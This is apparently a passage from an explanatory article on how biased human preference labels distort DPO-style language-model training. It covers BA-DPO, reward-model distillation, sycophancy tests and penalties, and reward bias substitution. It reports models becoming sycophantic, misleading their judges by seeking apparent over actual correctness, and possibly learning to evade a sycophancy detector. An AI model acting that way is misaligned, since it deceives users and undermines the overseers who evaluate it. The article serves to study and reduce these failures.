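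To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 labellers who favoured certain names by about 1 point on average. DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. With real labels from 227 people, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO adds, without reducing judged quality. But developers have to name the attribute in advance. In a test with two planted biases, naming only one left the other in the policy.

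Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, tested more directly whether a separate reward helps with biased data. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model that served as the truth. From these they chose sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Besides training policies with DPO and IPO, they fitted a reward model to each set and had the policy copy its reward gaps:

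loss = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − [implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂] )²

This is called *distillation*. It needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers.

A cautious version of the method uses five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data with a different balance of long and short preferred responses. In each batch, training moves the policy towards whichever reward model it already matches best, while a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference policy. In theory, this approximates the policy with the largest improvement under whichever of the five reward models is least favourable to it.

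When shorter summaries won at least half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without a reward model didn't give the same benefit, so the separate reward seems to have mattered.

However, every label in this experiment was correct, meaning that it matched the reward that served as the truth. The bias came only from which pairs the researchers selected. A reward model can learn to avoid relying on a misleading pattern of that kind, because the correct labels still reflect other differences in quality. If the labellers had overvalued length, the reward model would have learned their error. The five reward models also worked well partly because the researchers knew that length was the problem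 and varied it on purpose. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training didn't improve results. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of bias, and includes no comparison with PPO.

### Better labels and better tests

No loss function can detect a shared error from the labels alone, so the most reliable remedies add new information. Labellers need enough time, access to sources and a full record of what the system did. Checking whether they agree isn't enough, because labellers who share a bias will often agree on the wrong answer.

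A better judge can help a lot. Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic answers, then selected the best of 4,096 for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model, but only 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Rewarding checkable outcomes also helps. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often.

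Developers can also design data to expose a bias. For example, they can have a reward model rate the same essay twice, once when the user says they like it and once when the user says they don't. Because the essay hasn't changed, any difference in the ratings measures sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, then rebalancing it so that training doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed.

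If the bias remains, a penalty can offset it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that keeps such agreement from rising above the reference policy's level. In the earlier example, where the reward for every agreeing answer was 0.2 too high, the penalty is 0.2. They haven't trained a model with this penalty. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which a policy might learn to evade.

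Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice scores didn't change. Ordinary tests can miss this. The paper proves that on a fixed set of answers, a real fix, a switch to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results, even if the tester knows the true reward. Developers therefore need to examine the answers that the newly trained policy writes, and measure their length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their correctness. The paper reviews 30 published fixes and finds that none was reported with enough of this evidence to establish that it worked.
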